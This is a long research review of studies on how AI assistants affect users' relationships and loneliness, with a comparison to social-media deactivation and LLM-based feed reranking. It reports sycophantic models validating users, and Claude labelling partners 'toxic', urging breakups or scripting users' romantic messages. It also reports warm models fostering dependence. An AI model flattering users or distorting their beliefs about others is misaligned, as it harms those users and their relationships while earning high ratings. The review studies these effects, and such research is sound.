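In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from those close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, a sycophantic AI nevertheless provided the support and recognition that people wanted from their friends. Users rated it 0.54 SD higher than a neutral AI on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on recognition, but no better on practical advice.

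In the third study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs and then predicted how a conversation about it with a particular friend, partner or relative would go. Those who used the sycophantic AI expected to have to work harder to make that person understand (by 0.18 SD) than those who used the other AI, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). The study did not observe the real conversations.

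The longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. One version agreed with the user, a neutral one presented several perspectives, and a third challenged the user's reasoning. Another group had no AI. All three versions used GPT-4o, and the researchers had to run the neutral version's answers through the model a second time to remove remaining validation of the user.

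People who used the sycophantic version of the assistant became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to turn to the assistant and to people close to them was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD), but did not spend measurably less time with other people.

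Satisfaction may have dropped because the AI raised the standard by which participants judged other people. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, although these participants did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers could not randomly assign how understood participants felt, so something else may explain the connection.

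These effects are small, and both main results would have been easy to miss in a smaller trial. The researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. On the other hand, the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. The effects were also no stronger among people with weak social ties, so they may apply to fairly ordinary users. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and compared an AI told to agree with users to one that offered no validation. An ordinary assistant probably falls between the two.

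The last of the five studies suggests that letting people choose a style would not help much. In that study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, which were unlabeled, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found a similar preference in debates on general topics, where 1,000 participants rated models that shared their opinions as more trustworthy, competent and warm. Preferences like these help explain why training on user approval produces sycophancy.

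### Warmth and memory

An assistant can also seek closeness without agreeing with everything. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,028 British adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five levels of "relationship-seeking", from cold and formal to very warm. Relationship-seeking behaviour included joking, simulating emotion and showing personal interest in the user.

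The warmer models seemed more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the month, people with the warmer models were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew with time. At the end they were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. By the researchers' measure, a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

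About 23% of participants came to like their model less while feeling sadder to leave it, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also used the warm model for emotional conversations. The pattern is a trend in survey answers over four weeks and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

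In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood by their model as the weeks passed, while in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues they felt more understood. Perhaps the appeal of warmth fades sooner than that of agreement, but half of Kirk's participants were discussing politics, and the two teams asked different questions. The results for other relationships differ too. Kirk's warm models had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, with an estimate of 0.04 SD in the favourable direction and a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This does not contradict the drop in satisfaction, since a person can be a little less satisfied with conversations without being lonelier, but it is a reason to interpret that drop cautiously.

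Kirk and colleagues also gave some models access to the user's earlier conversations. This made the models seem slightly more like a friend than a tool but did not affect users' social health or how much they liked the models.

Akbulut and colleagues designed a five-day trial to look at personalisation more closely. Participants talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of each participant's earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality, and a third group's model had no personal information.

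Most of the changes over the five days happened in all three groups. For example, people said they were more likely to follow the model's advice, and they found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI. After the final session, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend (by 0.62 SD) or an expert (by 0.66 SD).

Personalisation affected advice-seeking and disclosure, but the effects differed depending on whether the model had a questionnaire profile of the user or remembered earlier chats. People whose model remembered earlier chats or had no personal information became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose model had a questionnaire profile did not, and they ended up 0.29 SD more comfortable asking an expert than people with the unpersonalised model. The researchers suggest that a model seems more like a machine when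 it recites facts from a questionnaire and more like a friend when it remembers earlier chats, but the trial did not test this.

Disclosure increased faster with the model that remembered earlier chats. Its users revealed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, but the difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. They did not report disclosing more, so they may not have noticed.

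Both personalised groups were also less inclined to take the model's advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The researchers suggest that people found it presumptuous for a model to know so much about them so soon. However, the model with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise answers are a likelier cause, at least for that group.

Akbulut and colleagues had no group without an AI, so answering the same questions repeatedly may have changed people's answers. But both trials suggest that an assistant's memory matters less than its manner and the habit of using it. Neither trial tested an agent that has read years of a family's email or compared an assistant with a social media feed.

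### How often serious cases occur

The experiments used short conversations and mostly mild problems. For serious cases, the best source is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation for the kinds of distortion listed in the table. The rates in the table are approximate and come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

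| What the conversation could distort | A moderate case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude who is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, the highest rate of any subject. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall averages low.

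The beliefs Claude most often risked distorting were about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some long conversations about romantic partners, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. In others, Claude wrote every message to a love interest for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before sending.

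The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,500 conversations, and that they had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100. These are probably underestimates, because most people don't return to tell a chatbot how the recipient reacted to a message. Those who did return often regretted sending the message, and some felt it "wasn't me". The rates are low, but at the rate for distorted beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have tens of thousands of severe cases among them.

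Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations highly. This tendency reversed when they seemed to have acted on the advice and gone against their own values, but not when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. If Claude wrongly convinced the resident that the brother was a manipulator, the resident might give it a thumbs-up and still be grateful months later. User ratings are therefore a particularly poor way to find this kind of error.

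### When AI helps people talk to one another

Asking for help with a difficult message can also go well. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who used AI to plan what to say to others. About half found it helpful. One man, who had struggled to pick up on hints, said "it's thanks to AI that I'm even dating my girlfriend now". The other half thought it had little or no effect on their relationships, though most of them wanted to keep using it, partly to stop things getting worse.

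Interviewees who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, because they had learned to manage on their own. This is the opposite of the predicted slow dependence. The evidence is weak, since people who like a tool may overrate its help, and interviews can't show how the same conversations would have gone without it. Still, asking an assistant to explain why a text might have hurt someone is different from asking it for the next line to send.

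An AI can also take part in a conversation between people. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides loved ones through shared memories. In a study with 48 participants, the chatbot increased positive feelings and self-disclosure more than a simpler version did. Relationship quality improved with both versions, so that improvement may have come from setting aside time to reminisce.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest this, since people were more willing to make amends after talking to a model that challenged them than after talking to one that endorsed what they had done. A much better test of whether AI helps people prepare for hard conversations would be to give some people a model that challenges them and others no advice, then ask both people in each conversation how it went.

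### Suggested replies and drafted messages

Research on AI in personal messages has mostly looked at writing. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises earlier experiments on "smart replies", the short answers that a messaging app offers for the user to tap. People who thought their conversation partner was using smart replies judged the partner less cooperative and more domineering. Yet actual use of smart replies improved how people saw each other, possibly because the suggestions were more positive than what people wrote themselves.

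Email research found a similar penalty. According to *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), which reviews this work, readers trusted a writer less when they learned AI had been involved, although people's stated views about AI did not always match their reactions. So the brother might like a warm, well-phrased apology and then think less of it if he found out AI had drafted it. This gives people a reason to hide the help, and a friend who later discovers it may also feel deceived.

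AI-written messages suit some relationships better than others. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI writing tools are most useful in formal settings, which have established conventions, and less necessary in informal ones. It also lists matching the writer's personal tone among the requirements for an email. A landlord is unlikely to mind a standard reply about a broken boiler, but the sender's brother may notice straight away if a message contains semicolons and the sender never uses them.

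These studies predate the personal agents of late 2026. A person who taps a suggested reply has at least seen the message and chosen an answer, but an agent that drafts replies to everything overnight makes it easier for the user to approve a reply without thinking about the person who will read it.

### Sorting and summarising messages

None of these studies tests whether an agent's sorting of messages weakens ties between people, but there are reasons to think it could. An agent that ranks messages by urgency would put a bill above a rambling note from an old friend. If it also learns from which messages the user answers, it could create the same feedback loop as a social media feed. Suppose the friend writes ten times a year and the user answers half of the messages they notice. If the agent mentions only four, and the user doesn't look for the rest, the friend gets two replies instead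 of five. The friend may then write less often, which could lead the agent to rank their messages even lower.

Summaries could have a subtler effect. The brother might write three paragraphs about their mother's hospital appointment, and the agent might report only that it is on Tuesday at ten. This summary would be accurate and useful, but it would omit that he sounded frightened and wanted company.

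The effect could just as easily be good. Research cited in the email paper found that as people receive more messages, they answer a smaller share of them and write shorter replies. How quickly someone replies also affects what the other person thinks of them. An agent that dealt with the bills and newsletters might give the resident time to answer the friend properly, and it could suggest getting in touch after a long silence.

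Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns new users of an agent to have its message sorting on or off for several months. They would measure how often, how quickly and at what length each user replied to friends and relatives. They would also need to survey those friends and relatives, with their consent, because users can't report on messages they never saw.

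## Loneliness and wellbeing: two weeks without an AI assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant affects people's social lives by taking it away. The study ran between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so sycophantic advice about friends and partners is unlikely to explain much of the results.

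The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to a control group that went without for one day. Because the control group also had to give something up, its members were less likely to drop out or to answer differently just because they were in the "normal" group. An extension in each person's Chrome browser blocked 36 AI services. It could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers relied on people to report using other assistants on their phones. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully.

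### Less lonely, but not measurably happier

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.03). A change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

People without assistants also reported seeing others in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and having more social support (by 0.10 SD). In short daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the fortnight. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, but its average over the two weeks was not statistically significant. Working hours didn't change noticeably, but the study did not measure how much work people got done.

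The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, but it was too small to show whether the drop in loneliness also improved people's mood. If mood improved half as much as loneliness did, the effect would be about 0.05 SD, which a trial of 625 people would usually miss.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had gone without it for two weeks were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 SD. That estimate is too imprecise to be good evidence that the effect had grown, since the range of uncertainty is about 0.03 to 0.30 SD. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, though they had not at the end of their two weeks without AI.

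It is not clear why the effect lasted. These participants reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Participants may have kept up the contacts they had made. Or managing without AI for two weeks may have made them feel better about themselves, so they answered all the questions a little more cheerfully.

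### Whether people asked each other for help instead

Zhao and colleagues explain the result by displacement: the assistant takes the place of contact with other people. A resident whose brother drives trains could text him to ask whether the 8:15 is running. An assistant is quicker and available at midnight, but a resident who asks it instead doesn't text the brother, and the two of them don't go on to talk about anything else. The researchers cite earlier work in which even minor exchanges with strangers improved people's mood and sense of belonging.

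At the end of the trial, people in the two-week group described in their own words how their social lives had changed. An AI model grouped the answers by theme. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a decline or mixed changes. In 19% of answers, people said they had sought out more contact.

Only 7.7% of participants mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If those participants accounted for the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by an average of about 1.3 SD (0.10 divided by 0.077), which is implausibly large. Either many more participants did this without mentioning it, which is possible because the question was open-ended, or something else contributed. Some mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), and others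 said they were more present in conversations (8.5%), but people might say the same after giving up a video game.

One result suggests that free time was not the main reason loneliness fell. People who spent longer with AI each day had more time to gain, but their loneliness fell no further than anyone else's. It fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since they weren't randomly assigned to join early.

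The researchers also tested this explanation by estimating how much of the drop in loneliness at the end came from changes in people's social lives after the first week. The estimates were 0.025 SD for time spent socialising and, in a separate analysis, 0.054 SD for satisfaction with social life. They describe this analysis as exploratory. They randomised access to AI but not socialising, so people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have gone out more as a result.

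### How much weight the trial can bear

All the social outcomes are self-reported, and participants could tell which group they were in. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks and then answers questions about friends and loneliness can guess what the researchers expect to find. The one-day control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But people trying to report a benefit would probably have reported better moods too, and the participants did not.

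The study also excluded the people who would have missed AI most. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the control group, and more of them completed the final survey (85.9% versus 74.3%). By a rough calculation, the extra dropouts could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the control participants who stayed, which seems unlikely. But a difference of only about 0.1 SD would have been enough to make the main result statistically insignificant. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for dropout and got estimates of similar size, though this works only as far as the characteristics they measured predict who leaves.

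The researchers had also planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, three times what they found. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too high, because an estimate usually has to be inflated by chance to reach it. OpenAI helped fund the participants' payments but had no role in the design or analysis, and it probably would not have wanted a finding that people are less lonely without ChatGPT.

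The result is promising enough to justify repeating the study with several thousand people. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that giving up an assistant makes some regular users slightly less lonely, but not to rely on the figure of 0.10.

### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

The closest comparison comes from the 2020 election project at Meta. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, while control groups deactivated for only the first week. About 19,900 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users took part. Before and after, they reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

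Emotional state improved by 0.060 SD among people who gave up Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who gave up Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Averaged over the separate questions, the effects were equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In an exploratory analysis, women aged 18 to 24 improved the most after leaving Instagram, by 0.11 SD.

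These figures are for people who actually stayed off the platform. The intention-to-treat effects, which are comparable with the figures for assistants, would be about 0.05 and 0.04 SD.

Neither trial measured loneliness. The best figure for it comes from *Digital bridges to social connection*, a review that pooled five trials in which young people cut down on social media.

| What people gave up or reduced | Change in loneliness | Change in emotional state |
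|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | −0.10 SD | No significant change |
| Facebook | Not measured | +0.060 SD |
| Instagram | Not measured | +0.041 SD, not significant after correction |
| Social media (five pooled trials) | −0.24, not significant | Not part of this analysis |

The margins of error in the table are too wide to conclude that assistants affect loneliness while platforms affect mood. The pooled estimate for social media has a margin of error from −0.50 to +0.02, so it is consistent with no effect and with one several times larger than the effect for assistants. At the follow-up, people who had given up assistants rated their emotional state 0.076 SD higher than the control group did. That result was far from significant, and its margin of error, from about −0.07 to +0.22, includes the Facebook effect. These trials therefore give no reason to think that assistants are either more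 or less harmful than platforms when it comes to loneliness or mood.

Other research on giving up social media is inconsistent. Allcott and colleagues calculate an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations from seven earlier experiments that lasted at least a week. But *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), which pooled a different set of studies, found no significant change in good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

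Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, may have found part of the reason. People who restricted all their use of digital media became less lonely and less stressed, while those who restricted only social media got few benefits and reported more negative emotion. HealthDay's *What a one week social media detox really does for young adults* describes a study in which anxiety and depression eased during a week off social media but loneliness did not. Participants in that study chose whether to take the break, so it is weaker evidence.

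Social media can take time away from friends, but many people also use it to keep in touch with them. Someone who quits Instagram may have more free time but get fewer invitations. The AI assistants people used in mid-2026 did not carry messages from friends, so people who gave them up did not lose contact in this way. This could explain how an assistant might still have a noticeable effect on loneliness, even though it takes up less of the day than social media.

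The Facebook trials also give a reason to be careful with self-reported time use. When Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use directly, people who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who gave up Instagram spent as long on their phones as before. An earlier Facebook experiment that relied on self-reports had suggested a larger shift to life offline. The extra socializing in the ChatGPT trial is also self-reported, so a record of calls, messages and movements would be a useful check.

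### Companions, assigned chatbots and a wellbeing app

If assistants displace contact with people, an AI designed for companionship might displace more of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Several of the researchers also worked on the ChatGPT trial.

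Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person (correlations of about −0.15 after adjustment for other factors), and less time in person was associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association of only about −0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of chatbot use. The remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was not significant after adjustment for time spent in person.

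This is consistent with chatbot use displacing in-person contact, but the same survey measured both, so people who were already at home may have turned to chatbots. Also, almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey.

A 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI ran into the same difficulty despite random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

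The trial is better known for finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one for a month made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

A study of an app called Flourish found the opposite. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to get access to the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users are feeling, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity. Some activities, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation, involve other people.

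Both groups became less lonely over the term, but students with the app improved faster. The gap grew by 0.05 points on the loneliness scale every two weeks, or about 0.15 points over the whole trial. The standardised figure of −0.03 describes this rate of change, so it can't be compared with the 0.10 SD from the ChatGPT trial. Students with the app also reported a stronger sense of belonging and more positive feelings. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

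Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Most of the significant results were only just significant. The waiting-list group also had nothing to do in place of the app. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* similarly points out that in social media research, people told to carry on as usual make a weak comparison group because they have no reason to expect an improvement. Some of the app's benefit may have come from receiving something that promised to help.

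### Why the results point in opposite directions

If both results are right, the products' different purposes could explain the difference. An assistant that answers a question well leaves its user with no need to ask anyone else. Flourish encourages its users to talk to people, so it succeeds when they have more contact. The effect on loneliness would then depend on how much contact a product prompts and how much it replaces. For example, an assistant that replaced two short conversations a week and prompted none would leave people slightly more isolated, while a wellbeing app that prompted one and replaced none would leave them slightly less isolated. This would be true even if both products used the same model, and Flourish did use OpenAI's models.

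The effect of an assistant also depends on what the user would do without it. A student with no one to talk to at eleven at night may lose nothing by talking to Sunnie, but an office worker who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet may miss a conversation with a friendly colleague. Cachia and colleagues cite laboratory research in which talking to a chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness. That finding is compatible with chatbots replacing human contact in the long term.

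The two trials also differed in that one removed a tool from people who had built habits around it, while the other introduced a tool to people who had no such habits. Adding and removing an assistant may not have equal and opposite effects. On X, switching the ranking algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off did not.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers should design assistants to support contact between people, for example by suggesting that the resident ask the brother about the strike. A company could easily test such prompts on a random half of its users, although people who want a train time may find them irritating.

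### The effect of what an assistant selects

None of these studies isolates the effect of an assistant's filtering. Blocking ChatGPT removed its choice of sources and its summaries, but also help with work, a conversation partner and a reason to look at a screen. Losing any of these could have reduced loneliness. The researchers' preferred explanation, displacement, doesn't involve filtering, because even a perfectly balanced assistant that left nothing out would save the resident from having to text the brother.

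The MIT and OpenAI trial came closer in one respect, because everyone kept using ChatGPT while the researchers varied its voice and the topic of conversation. They did not vary which information it picked. The companion study and the Flourish trial tested neither. For social media, researchers have at least studied use and ranking separately. Giving up Facebook improved people's mood slightly, whereas changing how X ranked posts had no detectable effect on wellbeing. These were different platforms in different years, so the contrast only hints that using a feed matters more for mood than the order of its posts.

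The ChatGPT trial also ended in July 2026, before Muse and Dots were available, so its result may not apply to agents that sort messages and handle errands that used to involve a phone call.

To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers could give everyone the same agent but have one group's morning briefing lead with a friend's message and a nearby street party, and the other group's lead with bills and national news. If filtering had an effect of 0.05 SD, half of what the ChatGPT trial found for the whole assistant, a simple comparison of the two groups would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would reduce that number, but Meta or OpenAI could still run the trial much more easily than a university could.

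## Language models that filter social media on the user's side

Researchers have tested filtering by itself on social media by putting a language model between a platform and its users. The model rearranged the posts, while everything else about the platform stayed the same. People could also use the same software to replace a feed built for engagement with one that suits their own purposes.

### How a browser extension rearranges a feed

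When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from the company's servers and then displays them. A browser extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser, can intercept that batch before it appears. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to run experiments this way without the platform's help:

1. The extension captures the posts and sends them to the researchers' server.
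2. A small, fast model picks out the relevant posts, such as political ones.
3. A language model scores each of those, for instance on how hostile it is.
4. The server puts the posts in a new order and returns them.
5. The browser displays them as if they had come from the platform in that order.

An extension can move posts down a feed fairly easily, but moving better ones up is harder because it receives only the posts the platform has already selected. If X sends fifty angry posts about a train strike, reordering them won't produce a calm one. To have more posts to choose from, researchers can add some from accounts they monitor or from other participants' feeds. An extension can also hide posts, change the displayed number of likes or reword what someone wrote.

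The method works in a browser but not in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling. Scoring also delays the feed, so researchers add the same delay to the control group's feed.

### Ten days with more or less hostility

Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X in July and August 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight, so one that only called the train drivers greedy would not have counted. Even so, hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

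The extension changed nothing for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserting extra ones into other people's. Each group had its own control group. People with fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards supporters of the other party on the 0 to 100 feeling thermometer, while those with more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8.

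The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more. Yet adding a few hostile posts a day (the median was about five) cooled people's feelings roughly as much as hiding nearly all of them warmed them, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could differ greatly. Anyone who controls such a filter could use it to inflame people as well as to calm them.

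About 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, by 5 and 4 points out of 100, and those who saw more reported similar increases. These differences were no longer significant in a survey the day after the experiment ended. That survey was too early to show how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

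### Five methods on three platforms

A much larger experiment tested whether filters could have such effects over months and on several platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers chose two ranking methods themselves and took three from a competition. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these five methods or to the platform's normal ranking.

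| Method | What the filter did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Bridging without toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of either party | Lower, not significant |
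| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

The second method shows how such a ranking differs from one built for engagement. Its score was roughly:

score = bridging − ½ × toxicity − ½ × divisive rhetoric

Suppose a train driver's account of a night shift gets 0.6 for bridging and 0.1 for each of the other two, for an overall score of 0.5. The post calling drivers greedy might get 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, for an overall score of −0.6. Replies raised that post's position under Twitter's old formula, but they don't affect this score.

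Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this was because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. The researchers compare the change with a long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the narrowing would undo about two and a half years of that rise.

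That comparison makes a small effect sound bigger than it is. The result passed the 5% test for statistical significance, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the filters did nothing, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. There are still two reasons to believe the result. The estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, and the ten-day experiment on X had also found an effect. The result doesn't conflict with Meta's null results, because the experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more.

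The methods increased time on X by about 19 seconds a day and reduced it by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. A platform therefore would not necessarily lose business by using a less divisive ranking, although one method, diverse approval, reduced time on X. The methods also raised trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even the method that added news did not improve people's scores on a short quiz about which of five headlines were true.

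Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mostly from adding news (0.068 SD) and challenging stereotypes (0.064 SD). The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the filters may have replaced some posts people valued. The method that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen people's experiences, so it had the best combination of results, though it was not reliably better than bridging alone.

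The results come from an unusual sample, because the researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find participants and only 3,739 completed the last survey, in January 2025. By then most of them had used a changed feed for three or four months, because the first weeks served as a baseline and some methods started late. The dropout rate was similar in every group, so dropout is less likely to have distorted the comparison.

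Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted one of these methods for everyone, because the change would reach phones and because politicians and journalists might write less divisive posts if such posts did better. This is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

The two experiments suggest that selecting which posts people see can, on its own, slightly change how they feel about political opponents. The lack of an effect on wellbeing is consistent with the earlier experiment on X's own ranking. Both filters left the wording of posts unchanged, so the experiments don't show how an assistant's summaries and rewrites affect people.

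### Middleware

The participants in these experiments did not choose their filter, but users could choose their own with middleware, third-party software that filters or ranks a platform's content. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that platforms hand political moderation to competing middleware companies, so that users could pick one whose approach they liked. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, Fukuyama thinks big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress.

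Critics objected that this would do nothing to stop hate speech and conspiracy theories, and might help them spread. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) replied that the aim was to reduce a few companies' power to spread or silence political messages. It was not to remove such speech, most of which is legal and protected as free speech. He asked readers who trusted Twitter's management at the time to imagine a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch owning the company, which Elon Musk bought the following year.

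Fukuyama's colleague Daphne Keller liked the idea but raised four problems in *The Future of Platform Power: Making Middleware Work*. Small middleware companies might not be able to process all of a platform's posts. Nobody knew how they would get paid, or who would pay for judging all that content. A filter that reads someone's feed would also read their friends' posts, some of which may have been meant only for friends. Fukuyama's group thought the law would have to make platforms share advertising revenue with middleware companies. By 2021 Fukuyama had concluded that only a light version was politically feasible, such as adding labels to the existing feed while the platforms still removed pornography and graphic violence.

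### Agents that choose for the user

Language models can judge a post by reading it, which makes it easier to filter social media without a platform's data. A conventional ranking algorithm learns what a post is like mainly from who clicks on it, so it needs records of millions of people's behaviour, which platforms won't share. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, argue that language models could therefore let a small company, or even a user with a good enough computer, run a competitive recommender.

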